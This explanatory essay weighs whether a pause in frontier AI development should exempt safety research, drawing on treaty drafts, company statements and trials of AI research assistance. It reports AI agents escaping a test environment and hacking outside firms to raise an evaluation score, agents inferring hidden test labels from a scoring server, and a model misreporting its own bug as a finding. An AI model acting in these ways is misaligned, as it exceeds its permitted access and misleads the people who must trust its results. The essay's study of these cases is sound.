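# Exempting alignment and safety research from an AI development pause

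## What a pause stops and what an exemption allows

A pause in AI development is a halt to increasing the capabilities of frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A company can pause voluntarily, a government can order its companies to pause, or several governments can bind one another to a pause by treaty. The pauses under debate in 2026 would begin when AI models can do much of AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI models.

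A company that pauses once it has a model able to do AI R&D has to decide what its staff may still do with that model. An exemption is a clause that lets named kinds of work continue during the pause. The usual candidate is safety research, meaning work to make AI systems behave as intended or to reduce the harm they can do. Some people think the whole purpose of pausing is to do that work. Critics expect developers to stretch the exemption until it covers the work the pause is meant to stop.

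### How developers make a frontier model and use it before release

Developers of a frontier model first collect a very large amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it, they run this data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any task. In post-training, they train the model further on chosen examples, reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't, and alternate between this and testing until the results meet their specification. They then connect the model to other software, such as filters, web access and a chat window, and deploy it to customers or inside the company.

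Internal use is use by the developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the public also has access. It often starts before release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) names Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as models that their developers appear to have used internally before release. A developer can also use a model internally without ever releasing it, so a rule that only governed releases would miss much of what matters here. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) collects some developers' statements about their internal use. Anthropic said that it used its Mythos model widely in the later stages of the model's development, and OpenAI said that its researchers used Codex, a coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions.

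The most detailed public account of such use is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. By May of that year, the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the second figure overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code, not their value. The company also runs a better-controlled test with every release, in which the model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speedup on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. People at Anthropic were still better than Claude at choosing which problems to work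 on and which results to believe.

A model that writes training code and runs experiments quickly helps its developer find better training methods sooner. The worry is that the next model then arrives earlier and is a better researcher, so the one after it may come earlier still. In the limiting case, AI systems design and build their successors without people, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The companies are aiming at something close to this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, setting goals of an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI has since announced that it reached the first goal, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

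The size of the acceleration is much less certain. A process can go no faster than its slowest step, and Anthropic has already found that human code review is a bottleneck. IFP, a Washington think tank, acknowledges that even fully automating AI R&D might only keep capabilities growing at their current rate. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pre-training at Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that models were taking over more of the work every month and that he did not know how far this would go.

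### Thresholds, pauses and waiting periods

In the proposals at issue, the pause begins when a model reaches the research-automation threshold, the capability level at which it can do much or all of AI R&D. "Much or all" covers a wide range. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of draft rules from AI Futures, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, models limits that begin once AI has fully automated software engineering. A model could reach that point and still need people to decide which experiments are worth running.

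Pacing means slowing the arrival of more capable models without necessarily stopping work on them. Supporters of a pause would set the rate of progress at zero, but Dean Ball of OpenAI, who supports pacing, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. He explained this in a comment that appears in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter.

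A waiting period is narrower than either. For a fixed time after training a new model, the developer may not use it to build more capable models, but it may still use older ones to do so. AI Futures suggests nine months. Anthropic has adopted 14 days, as The Straits Times reported at the end of November in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A pause with an exemption must also specify what work may continue in the meantime, and the same is true of a waiting period.

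Four kinds of safety research come up constantly in the proposals:

- Alignment research looks for ways to make a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend.
- Evaluation measures what a model can do and what it tends to do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network.
- Red-teaming is deliberate attack on a model or its safeguards, so that the developer finds the weak points before anyone else does.
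- Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, with the aim of explaining why it produces the outputs it does.

### One model and its uses

Suppose a developer finishes training a model past the research-automation threshold, and a pause begins the same day. The table shows what would happen to seven possible uses of that model under three versions of the rule. The "full pause" follows the simplest of AI Futures' options, in which a company may use its compute (the processing capacity used to train and run models) only to serve outside customers and must leave the rest idle.

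| Use of the new model | Full pause | Pause that exempts testing only | Pause that exempts all safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Writing training code for a more capable successor | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Generating data to train that successor | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Planning and running alignment experiments | Stops | Stops | Continues |
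| Undergoing tests for dangerous abilities | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Undergoing red-teaming | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Monitoring other models for bad behaviour | Stops | Stops | Continues |

Under the full pause, a developer may sell a model to millions of people but cannot run any safety experiments on it. AI Futures proposes this version only as a stopgap. It leaves inspectors very little to interpret, because they only have to check whether the chips are serving customers. The group would like to make room for safety research, but expects it to be hard to distinguish from capabilities research. A developer that cannot test a new model also has no good way of knowing whether it is fit to sell, so it would probably keep selling its older ones.

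The two exemptions differ only in the rows for alignment experiments and monitoring, where the new model carries out the work. In the testing and red-teaming rows, people or older models can examine the new model.

Studying a new model is different from using it as a researcher. Studying it covers evaluation, red-teaming and interpretability work on the model. Using it as a researcher means having it plan, code or run safety research. Using it for monitoring is not strictly research, but it belongs in the second category because people would be relying on the model's judgement.

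The same name can cover both studying the new model and using it as a researcher. Red-teaming, for example, can mean that staff attack the new model to see how it fails, or that they use the new model to attack a different one. Charnock and colleagues list "model evaluations" among privileged internal tasks, alongside AI R&D and safety research, and they mean evaluations that a model helps to carry out. A clause that exempted "evaluation" without specifying whether the new model is being evaluated or is helping to evaluate another would allow both. Alignment experiments are ambiguous in the same way. If people train copies of the new model to see whether its behaviour changes, they are studying the model, even though the experiment counts as alignment research.

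To study a model, a developer needs access to it and a secure place to run it, but doesn't need to trust anything it produces. Using the model as a researcher requires the developer to trust the results or be able to check them. It also involves the skills that the pause is meant to keep from being applied to the next model, since designing experiments, writing training code and analysing results are the same tasks whether the aim is a safer model or a stronger one. But a model past the threshold could do a great deal of research, and a pause that allowed only testing would leave nearly all of that capacity unused.

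People who want slower development often want both to study AI models and to use them to do research. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, in a comment thezvi also reproduces, listed what he would do with the extra time. His list includes much better interpretability and thorough investigations of individual incidents of AI misbehaviour, which only require the model to be available for study. It also includes a large effort to automate alignment research and putting a lot of powerful AI labour onto ambitious alignment projects. An exemption only for testing would not allow the newest model to be used for those last two.

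### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The question became somewhat more urgent in the summer of 2026. In June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development in response.

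A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reprints it in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that society may need the option to buy time, but that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

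*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted that same day, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees account for 533, OpenAI employees for 330, Google employees for 191 and Meta employees for 62. Willison (2026) reports that the list had 1,324 signatures by 2 August. The signatories' seniority matters more here than their number. They include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

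The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause but wanted one to be possible later. In the text they signed, the time gained is for addressing emerging risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight. Some of that work would presumably fall to the companies, but the text does not specify which projects they could continue or whether they could use the newest models for them. IFP found the request broad enough to fit many policies and listed which AI R&D activities to pace among the open questions.

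The vague wording probably helped to gather signatures, and some signatories' comments show the range of positions it covers. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down should mean turning more of the industry's capabilities towards safety research, without any reduction in research and development. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Lauren Deason, an evaluations engineer at Meta, noted that the ability to pace the frontier needed a much clearer definition.

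## Deciding whether to exempt safety research at all

People who disagree about whether a pause should exempt safety research differ mainly over how long a pause could last and whether anyone outside an AI company could tell its safety research from its capabilities research, the work that makes models more able. They mostly agree on the danger from AI.

### The case for an exemption

In outline, the argument is:

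1. Developers don't yet know how to make very capable AI systems safe, and finding out takes time.
2. A pause buys some of that time, probably a few years at most.
3. Capable models make the research much faster, and researchers can't do some of it without them.
4. A pause that leaves those models idle therefore wastes much of the time it buys.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, makes this case in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He argues that human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so a pause that relied on them alone would have to be very long if the problem turns out to be hard. He calls alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI, "the key goal of capability restraint", where "capability restraint" means slowing or stopping AI development. The rules of a pause would then have to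 guarantee researchers enough compute and access to sufficiently capable models.

Carlsmith expects a short pause because training methods keep improving. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Progress would probably slow if fewer people and chips were working on it, though automated research could speed it up again. He thinks a large coalition of countries could hold a pause for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

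Carlsmith also estimates when another year of delay is worth having. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. If safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would remove both dangers, then each year of waiting has to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, depending on whether one counts threats to civilisation or individual deaths. He thinks the early gains from alignment research would easily achieve this for some years. He doesn't apply the calculation to exemptions, but it implies that a pause without alignment research would have to reduce the risk by the same amount in some other way, such as through better security or regulation.

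IFP goes further and includes the transfer of resources in its definition of "pacing", so a company that stopped risky work but left its chips idle would not be pacing. Under its proposal, the government would identify the AI R&D activities likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute out of those activities. The company could use them to expand the use of existing AI or to do research that makes further automation safer, whether by improving the models or by making society more resilient.

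IFP's definition permits safety research without requiring any, since a company could comply by moving all the freed compute to paying customers. It also covers only staff and compute, not whether the safety researchers may use the new model.

The case for an exemption depends mostly on the claim that capable models make the research much faster. If a controlled comparison showed that teams with older models made nearly as much progress, developers would have little reason to use the new model as a researcher. IFP cites an experiment in which Anthropic's models outperformed two human researchers on an open safety problem, but the drafter needs a comparison between new and older models. The case for studying the new model is much easier to make, because it would fail only if testers could find all of the new model's faults in its predecessors, which is unlikely.

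### The 2023 argument about feedback loops

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose used an earlier version of the case to argue against any pause. Engineers almost never get a complex system right on the first attempt, so they build it, watch how it behaves and correct it. Belrose thought a pause would interrupt this process because researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. In her view, developers could already align GPT-4 pretty well.

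She based this on the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran occasional toy experiments, and she thought very little of it had helped. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions.

One commenter on the essay asked whether Belrose really believed that nobody could do any more useful alignment work without stronger models, and thought there was plenty left to do. Another estimated that GPT-4 and its contemporaries offered at least six months of work, after which developers could allow a little more progress to test the results. Others pointed out that very few people had worked on alignment before 2020, so the field's poor results might only reflect its small size. Belrose replied that she expected the research to get considerably worse during a pause, but not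 to revert entirely to theory. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're not ready* the same year that people could already learn a huge amount about alignment by studying existing models.

One respondent questioned her assumption about the purpose of a pause. They argued that a pause would also hold back capabilities, so alignment research would fall no further behind, and that governments could use the time to write standards and regulations. If giving governments that time is the main reason to pause, leaving models idle is a much smaller loss.

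The replies make it doubtful that a pause in 2023 would have stalled the field, but Belrose was right that researchers learn new things from stronger models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a closed test environment, which GPT-4 was too weak to do. The incident also makes her confidence about alignment look premature. If a pause begins at the research-automation threshold, her argument is a good reason to let people study the model that triggered it. It also points to a loss that no exemption can prevent, because nobody would be allowed to build a more capable successor. Researchers could retrain copies of the model to see whether a correction works, but they couldn't test it on a successor.

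Two other points in Belrose's essay count against an exemption. She observed that the main advances in alignment had also made models more useful, and concluded that alignment and capabilities were "almost inseparable". If so, an exemption for alignment research would also permit capabilities research. She also predicted that researchers would need official approval for safety work, in case it advanced capabilities, and that this would slow the work down as drug regulation slows medicine. An exemption could therefore lead to much less research than its wording suggests.

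### The case against an exemption

The opposing argument has a similar structure:

1. Most research on frontier models improves both safety and capabilities.
2. A developer knows far more about its own projects than a regulator does, and it benefits from having them count as safety research.
3. Permitted research keeps the developer's staff, compute and models ready for forbidden research.
4. An exemption therefore lets through an unknown amount of the work that the pause should stop, and makes the pause easier to abandon.

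AI Futures accepts the first two premises even though it would like an exemption. It expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and it thinks a regulator would struggle to classify projects because the company holds the information and many projects really are ambiguous. Spillover, the gain in capabilities from work done as safety research, can happen without bad faith. For example, a team that finds out why a model ignores instructions may also find out how to make it finish more tasks.

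The third premise needs more care. AI Futures warns that a long agreement could build up "dry tinder", chiefly compute that companies aren't using for capabilities research. If the agreement collapsed, they could turn all of it to AI R&D at once, and capabilities might jump. But a pause with no exemption has the same problem, since the chips still exist whether they are idle or serving customers. An exemption would also keep together a research team that has spent the whole pause running experiments on the newest model and knows how to get the most out of it. That team could move to capabilities research within days, while one that had broken up two years earlier would take longer.

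The case against an exemption depends on the premise that regulators can't tell safety research from capabilities research. Mixed research would be tolerable if an inspector could estimate the spillover from each project and reject the worst ones. A trial in which independent auditors sorted a company's real projects could seriously weaken the case, if the auditors agreed with one another and the company's models gained little from the projects they approved. Some spillover would be acceptable, because several months' worth of safety research would justify losing two weeks of a pause. Opponents therefore have to argue that the spillover would be large, or that nobody could find out how large it was.

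### MIRI's proposed agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, wants governments to stop AI development well before the research-automation threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out its proposal as a draft treaty with commentary. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. The treaty would have no end date, and its drafters think the halt might have to last decades.

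The treaty's main cap is on the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. It would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which was near the frontier in 2025. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an official list.

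To enforce these limits, governments would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10^24.

The treaty also restricts research, even when it uses no large training run. The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many unmonitored sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. A division of the technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody may carry out, fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general AI abilities.

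There is no general exemption for safety research, but a good deal of it would remain legal:

| Safety work | Treatment under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Running an existing model, or studying its internal workings | Allowed, with monitoring of any large chip cluster |
| Training experiments up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Larger training experiments below the caps | Allowed if inspectors approve and every technique is on the official list |
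| Training runs above the caps | Banned, unless the technical body grants a special permission, for which safety evaluations are one of the listed grounds |
| Testing newly trained models | The technical body may require tests, which its own officials carry out |
| Developing training methods that also make general-purpose models much more capable | Restricted, whatever the researcher's purpose |

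These rules restrict research based on what it could lead to, regardless of its purpose. A researcher could continue studying why an existing model lies. If the same researcher found a training method that made models both more honest and much more capable, work on that method would be restricted. Anyone with a new alignment technique could try it only in small runs until officials added it to the list.

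Nothing in the draft stops people from asking an existing model to help plan this work. Scher and colleagues could allow this because they were writing about the models of August 2025, which they thought weren't obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They want the halt to begin before anyone builds a model that can automate AI research. If such a model already existed, they argue, governments would have to control how people used it as well as what they trained, and the controls would be more invasive. Inspectors can detect a training run much more easily than they can tell whether an existing model is doing dangerous research. A pause that starts at the research-automation threshold would begin with such a model already built, so a drafter can't simply copy MIRI's permissive treatment of existing models.

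The drafters dislike banning research and give three reasons for thinking it necessary:

- Steady improvement in methods cuts the compute needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, an unsupervised run of 10^22 FLOP would, after a little over four years, produce a model as capable as a run of 10^24 does today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits until they were monitoring home computers.
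- Some discoveries arrive all at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress.
- An entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips, and limits on chips would then achieve very little.

Scher and colleagues also consider the objection that a short pause would be enough because AI could do the alignment research. They think this might work with a detailed plan and much more caution than the field now shows, but they call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. The first systems able to do research may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and building stronger ones adds to the danger. People would also have to trust those systems or control them. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but nobody can be confident it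 would be long enough.

The draft's weak point is how the halt would end. The suggested conditions for lifting it include an alignment field with years of demonstrated success and a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. Somebody has to do that research, but the draft neither sets aside compute for it nor explains how researchers could demonstrate success when nobody may build the models their methods are for. As a partial answer, Carlsmith notes, MIRI's leaders have argued that humanity should enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the enhanced people. He expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changes to biological brains, and he suspects that the enhanced researchers would eventually need to work on real AI systems too.

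Carlsmith and MIRI draw opposite conclusions from the same estimate of how fast training methods improve. Carlsmith concludes that a pause will be short and that researchers must use the time, while MIRI concludes that governments must stop the research so that the pause can be long. MIRI's argument therefore depends on governments being able to enforce a research ban in one another's territory. Scher and colleagues are hopeful because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so inspectors could interview them and track their jobs. Carlsmith thinks one country would struggle to rule out a secret state project in another, and that the surveillance needed to be sure would itself be frightening. Proof of even one successful secret programme would badly damage the case for a long pause without an exemption. If inspectors reliably caught such programmes, Carlsmith's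 case would lose much of its urgency.

### AI Futures' conditional exemption

AI Futures takes a position between these two. It discusses exemptions mainly in connection with its nine-month waiting period. The group writes that the rule would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring. If the exemptions made the rule too complicated or too easy to game, the group would drop them and keep the waiting period.

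It also has a fallback that avoids sorting projects one by one. The government would require each company to use a fixed share of its compute for safety research and to publish the results along with most of the code. It would ban safety research on the rest of the company's compute. A company that used the published share for capabilities research would be funding work that its competitors could use for free. Auditors would mostly have to check that the work had been published, which is much easier than judging what it was for. However, companies might keep their best methods out of the published experiments, which would make the results less relevant to their real models.

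I find it hard to do better than this as a starting point — 

but AI Futures sets no test for how much complexity or gaming would be too much. Without one, companies would defend the exemption long after it had stopped working, and sceptics would call for its removal at the first dispute. The position also assumes that a regulator would notice the gaming before it did much harm. The group wants auditors to keep measuring the capabilities of companies' internal models, which would help. If a company could make a large advance under the exemption between one measurement and the next, dropping the exemption afterwards would come too late.

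Dropping the exemption would also have a downside by AI Futures' own reasoning. The group thinks time is most valuable late in the automation of AI research, partly because the AI systems of that period could help with alignment. A waiting period without exemptions keeps the newest of those systems out of alignment work for nine months.

### How the length of the pause changes the answer

Capabilities progress from exempt research does far more damage in a long pause than in a short one, because it accumulates. Suppose, for illustration, that exempt research lets capabilities advance at a twentieth of their normal rate. This would add up to less than three weeks of ordinary progress over a one-year pause, but a full year of progress over a twenty-year pause. A year of progress at the rate of automated research could be enough to reach the systems the pause was supposed to prevent.

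The benefit, by contrast, shrinks as the pause gets longer. In a pause of a few months, human researchers could finish only a few projects, so nearly all of the extra safety research would have to come from capable models. Over twenty years, people could train a new generation of researchers and work through the problem with older models. A short pause therefore favours letting the new model work as a researcher, while a very long one favours only studying it.

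Nobody drafting the rule will know how long the pause will last. If a government grants no exemption because it expects the pause to last decades, and it lasts three years, safety researchers will have spent those years without their best tools. A government that starts with an exemption can narrow it later, although people will still know any training methods discovered in the meantime. On balance, this favours starting with an exemption, provided the early spillover is small enough to measure and correct.

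### How the enforcer changes the answer

A company that pauses voluntarily understands its own projects, so it doesn't have the regulator's lack of knowledge, but nobody outside can hold it to its own definition of safety research. Carlsmith distinguishes a company that "burns a lead", slowing down only until its rivals catch up, from one that drops out of the race. A company burning a lead may have only months, and would gain very little from slowing down if it didn't use its best model for safety research. One that drops out can put more of its resources into safety research and publish the results for everyone, but its models will soon fall behind the frontier.

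A national government can appoint a neutral regulator that sees companies' secrets without passing them to competitors, as aviation and drug regulators already do. That makes an exemption easier to police, but a country pausing alone would have little time to refine a complicated one. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. AI Futures estimates about a year, because Chinese developers rely partly on copying American models and methods and would lose that help. The regulator would therefore need a simple exemption that it had tried out beforehand.

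A treaty could last for years, possibly decades, which leaves time to improve the rules, but the parties would trust one another much less. To confirm that a project is safety research, foreign inspectors may need to see the methods behind a country's best models. Carlsmith worries that secrets shared with an international body would reach hidden projects and shorten the pause. He thinks this is a bigger problem for approving new models than for safety research, since countries wouldn't have to share all of their safety work. They would still have to convince one another that the work they kept private was safety research, and if a government couldn't do so, its rivals might agree only to a treaty with no exemption.

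## Estimating what the newest models add to safety research

The benefit of an exemption is how much more a developer's safety researchers would learn with the newest model than with the best older one, which they could use without an exemption. Most experiments instead compare a model with people working without one, or with the standard an employer would expect.

Safety research that uses an older model in place of the newest can still be done, but it is slower and lower in quality. When researchers are studying the newest model itself, an older one often can't replace it.

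### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the trial that IFP cites, in which Anthropic's models beat two human researchers by 97% to 23%. These figures are shares of a gap, not improvements in performance as IFP describes them.

The problem was weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems smarter than themselves, and researchers imitate this today by having a weak model teach a stronger one. Here both models were small and freely available. The weak model labelled examples, such as which of two chat replies was better, and made many mistakes. The strong model then trained with the help of those labels, with the aim of making it better than its teacher.

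The score is the "performance gap recovered". If the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 75% recovers three quarters of the gap and scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and reached 0.97. The copies worked 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours, so the copies had roughly seven times as much working time.

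The agents also had an easier task in some ways. The people tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit unlimited attempts to a server that returned the score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this repeated scoring made the test set more like a practice set.

People supplied a good deal:

- They chose the problem and the measure of success.
- They built the datasets and tried to remove shortcuts from them.
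- They gave the agents working code for the human methods.
- They pointed each agent in a different, loosely worded direction. Without this the agents soon settled on similar ideas, and scored almost three times the human figure instead of more than four times.
- They looked for cheating afterwards and found it. Some agents changed their answer to a single test example, resubmitted, and worked out the correct label from whether the score rose.

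Nobody on the team had predicted the cheating. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's own summary of the work, reports that the team disqualified those entries, so the 0.97 doesn't depend on them.

The methods worked unevenly outside the original chat data. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The team didn't try the best method at full scale, so it may still work there.

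I take this as good evidence that AI can speed up some safety research, but weak evidence for an exemption, because the trial used an older model, Opus 4.6. Since publishing the result in April 2026, Anthropic has released Opus 5.5 and several models in its larger Fable line. If a pause began now, Opus 4.6 and these newer models would still be available. So the trial also makes the alternative to an exemption, doing safety research with existing models, look better.

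The code and datasets are public, so someone could repeat the trial with a newer model at a similar cost. They would have to change what it measures, though, because Opus 4.6 scored so close to the maximum of 1 that a better model could do little more than reach that score sooner.

### How much faster people work with a newer model

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is much closer to what a drafter needs. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. They all had eight hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model, which means giving an existing model some further training. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

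This was a pilot with one task, ordinary AI engineering that would be just as useful for capabilities research. But unlike Wen and colleagues' trial, it isolates the newer model's contribution.

A researcher who gets 1.8 times faster at one part of the job doesn't get 1.8 times as much done overall. METR (2026) has a formula for this, which it applied in July to researchers at Anthropic. It divides the job into coding and everything else:

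$$U = \left(\beta\, g^{\,\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here *U* is how much more the researcher achieves in the same time, *g* is the speed-up on coding, *β* is the share of the researcher's time that coding took before the speed-up, and *σ* is how easily extra code can substitute for other work. For instance, a researcher might run twenty experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. METR doesn't know the right value of *σ* for AI research, so it tries a range.

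METR's baseline was the time before AI, but the same algebra works with the older model as the baseline. For the table, I assumed that half of a safety researcher's time goes on work that the newer model speeds up. The tenfold speed-up in the second row is also my assumption.

| Speed-up on that half | Extra code can't replace other work (σ = 0) | It can partly (σ = 1) | It can easily (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
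| 1.8 times, as in METR's pilot | 1.29 | 1.34 | 1.40 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.50 |

With the pilot's speed-up, the answer hardly depends on *σ*. Over AI Futures' nine-month waiting period, the newer model would add as much work as the older one would do in another two and a half to three and a half months. Over Anthropic's 14 days, it would add four to six days' work. Carlsmith points out that time matters even if AI does most of the alignment work. At the table's middle value, nine months with the newer model produce about as much research as twelve with the older one. A drafter who distrusts the exemption could therefore get about the same amount of research by making the pause a third longer, if the pause can last that long.

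In the second row, if the model that triggers the pause is ten times faster than its predecessor on half the work, nine months of exempt research could be worth anywhere from seven extra months to more than three extra years. A model that could also do the other half would add even more. Most of the uncertainty about the benefit comes from not knowing how much the last model before the pause will improve on its predecessor.

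Gains from new models have been uneven so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes and prefers Opus 5.5 for editing, but he uses Fable 5.2 for anything difficult, complex or long. Anthropic's results on the Remote Labor Index fit this pattern. Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the index's paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, against about 21% for Opus 5.5. Those projects aren't safety research, but the results suggest that the newest model adds most on long pieces of work, which are also the ones a developer would most like to hand over to AI.

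The companies have better evidence than they publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusually good access, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Even with that evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. A regulator with the right to see it would be better placed than the public, but shouldn't expect a precise estimate.

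### Research without a clear score

A computer can score every attempt at METR's script task and the weak-to-strong problem, but much of safety research can't be scored this way. For example, nobody can score whether a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well with real power.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on the less tidy work its staff do, such as planning research projects, running pilot experiments and designing graphics. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) graded six models against the standard they expect of employees. A score of 100% on a task would mean that Epoch could safely hand that task to the model. The top scorers, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

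In one failure especially relevant to safety research, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A safety researcher who trusted that report would have drawn a false conclusion about a model's abilities, and no score would have revealed the error.

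In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Again, none of the six reached the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to have a model judge research as well as do it.

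The two rounds also allow a rough comparison of newer models with older ones. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points more than Fable 5.1 had scored in October. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra. If the tasks were equally hard in both rounds, Anthropic's newest model added a lot and OpenAI's added nothing, so an exemption would have been worth much more at Anthropic that month. A rule that exempts "the newest model" doesn't account for this difference.

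Models can do badly even on research tasks with a clear score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models had to invent a new training technique and match the gains from one that human researchers had recently published. None of the models had seen the paper. Their best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These models were competing with an original idea good enough to publish, whereas Wen and colleagues' agents were competing with what two people could do in a week by tuning other people's methods. I suspect this accounts for a lot of the difference between 97% and 15%, though the problems differ too.

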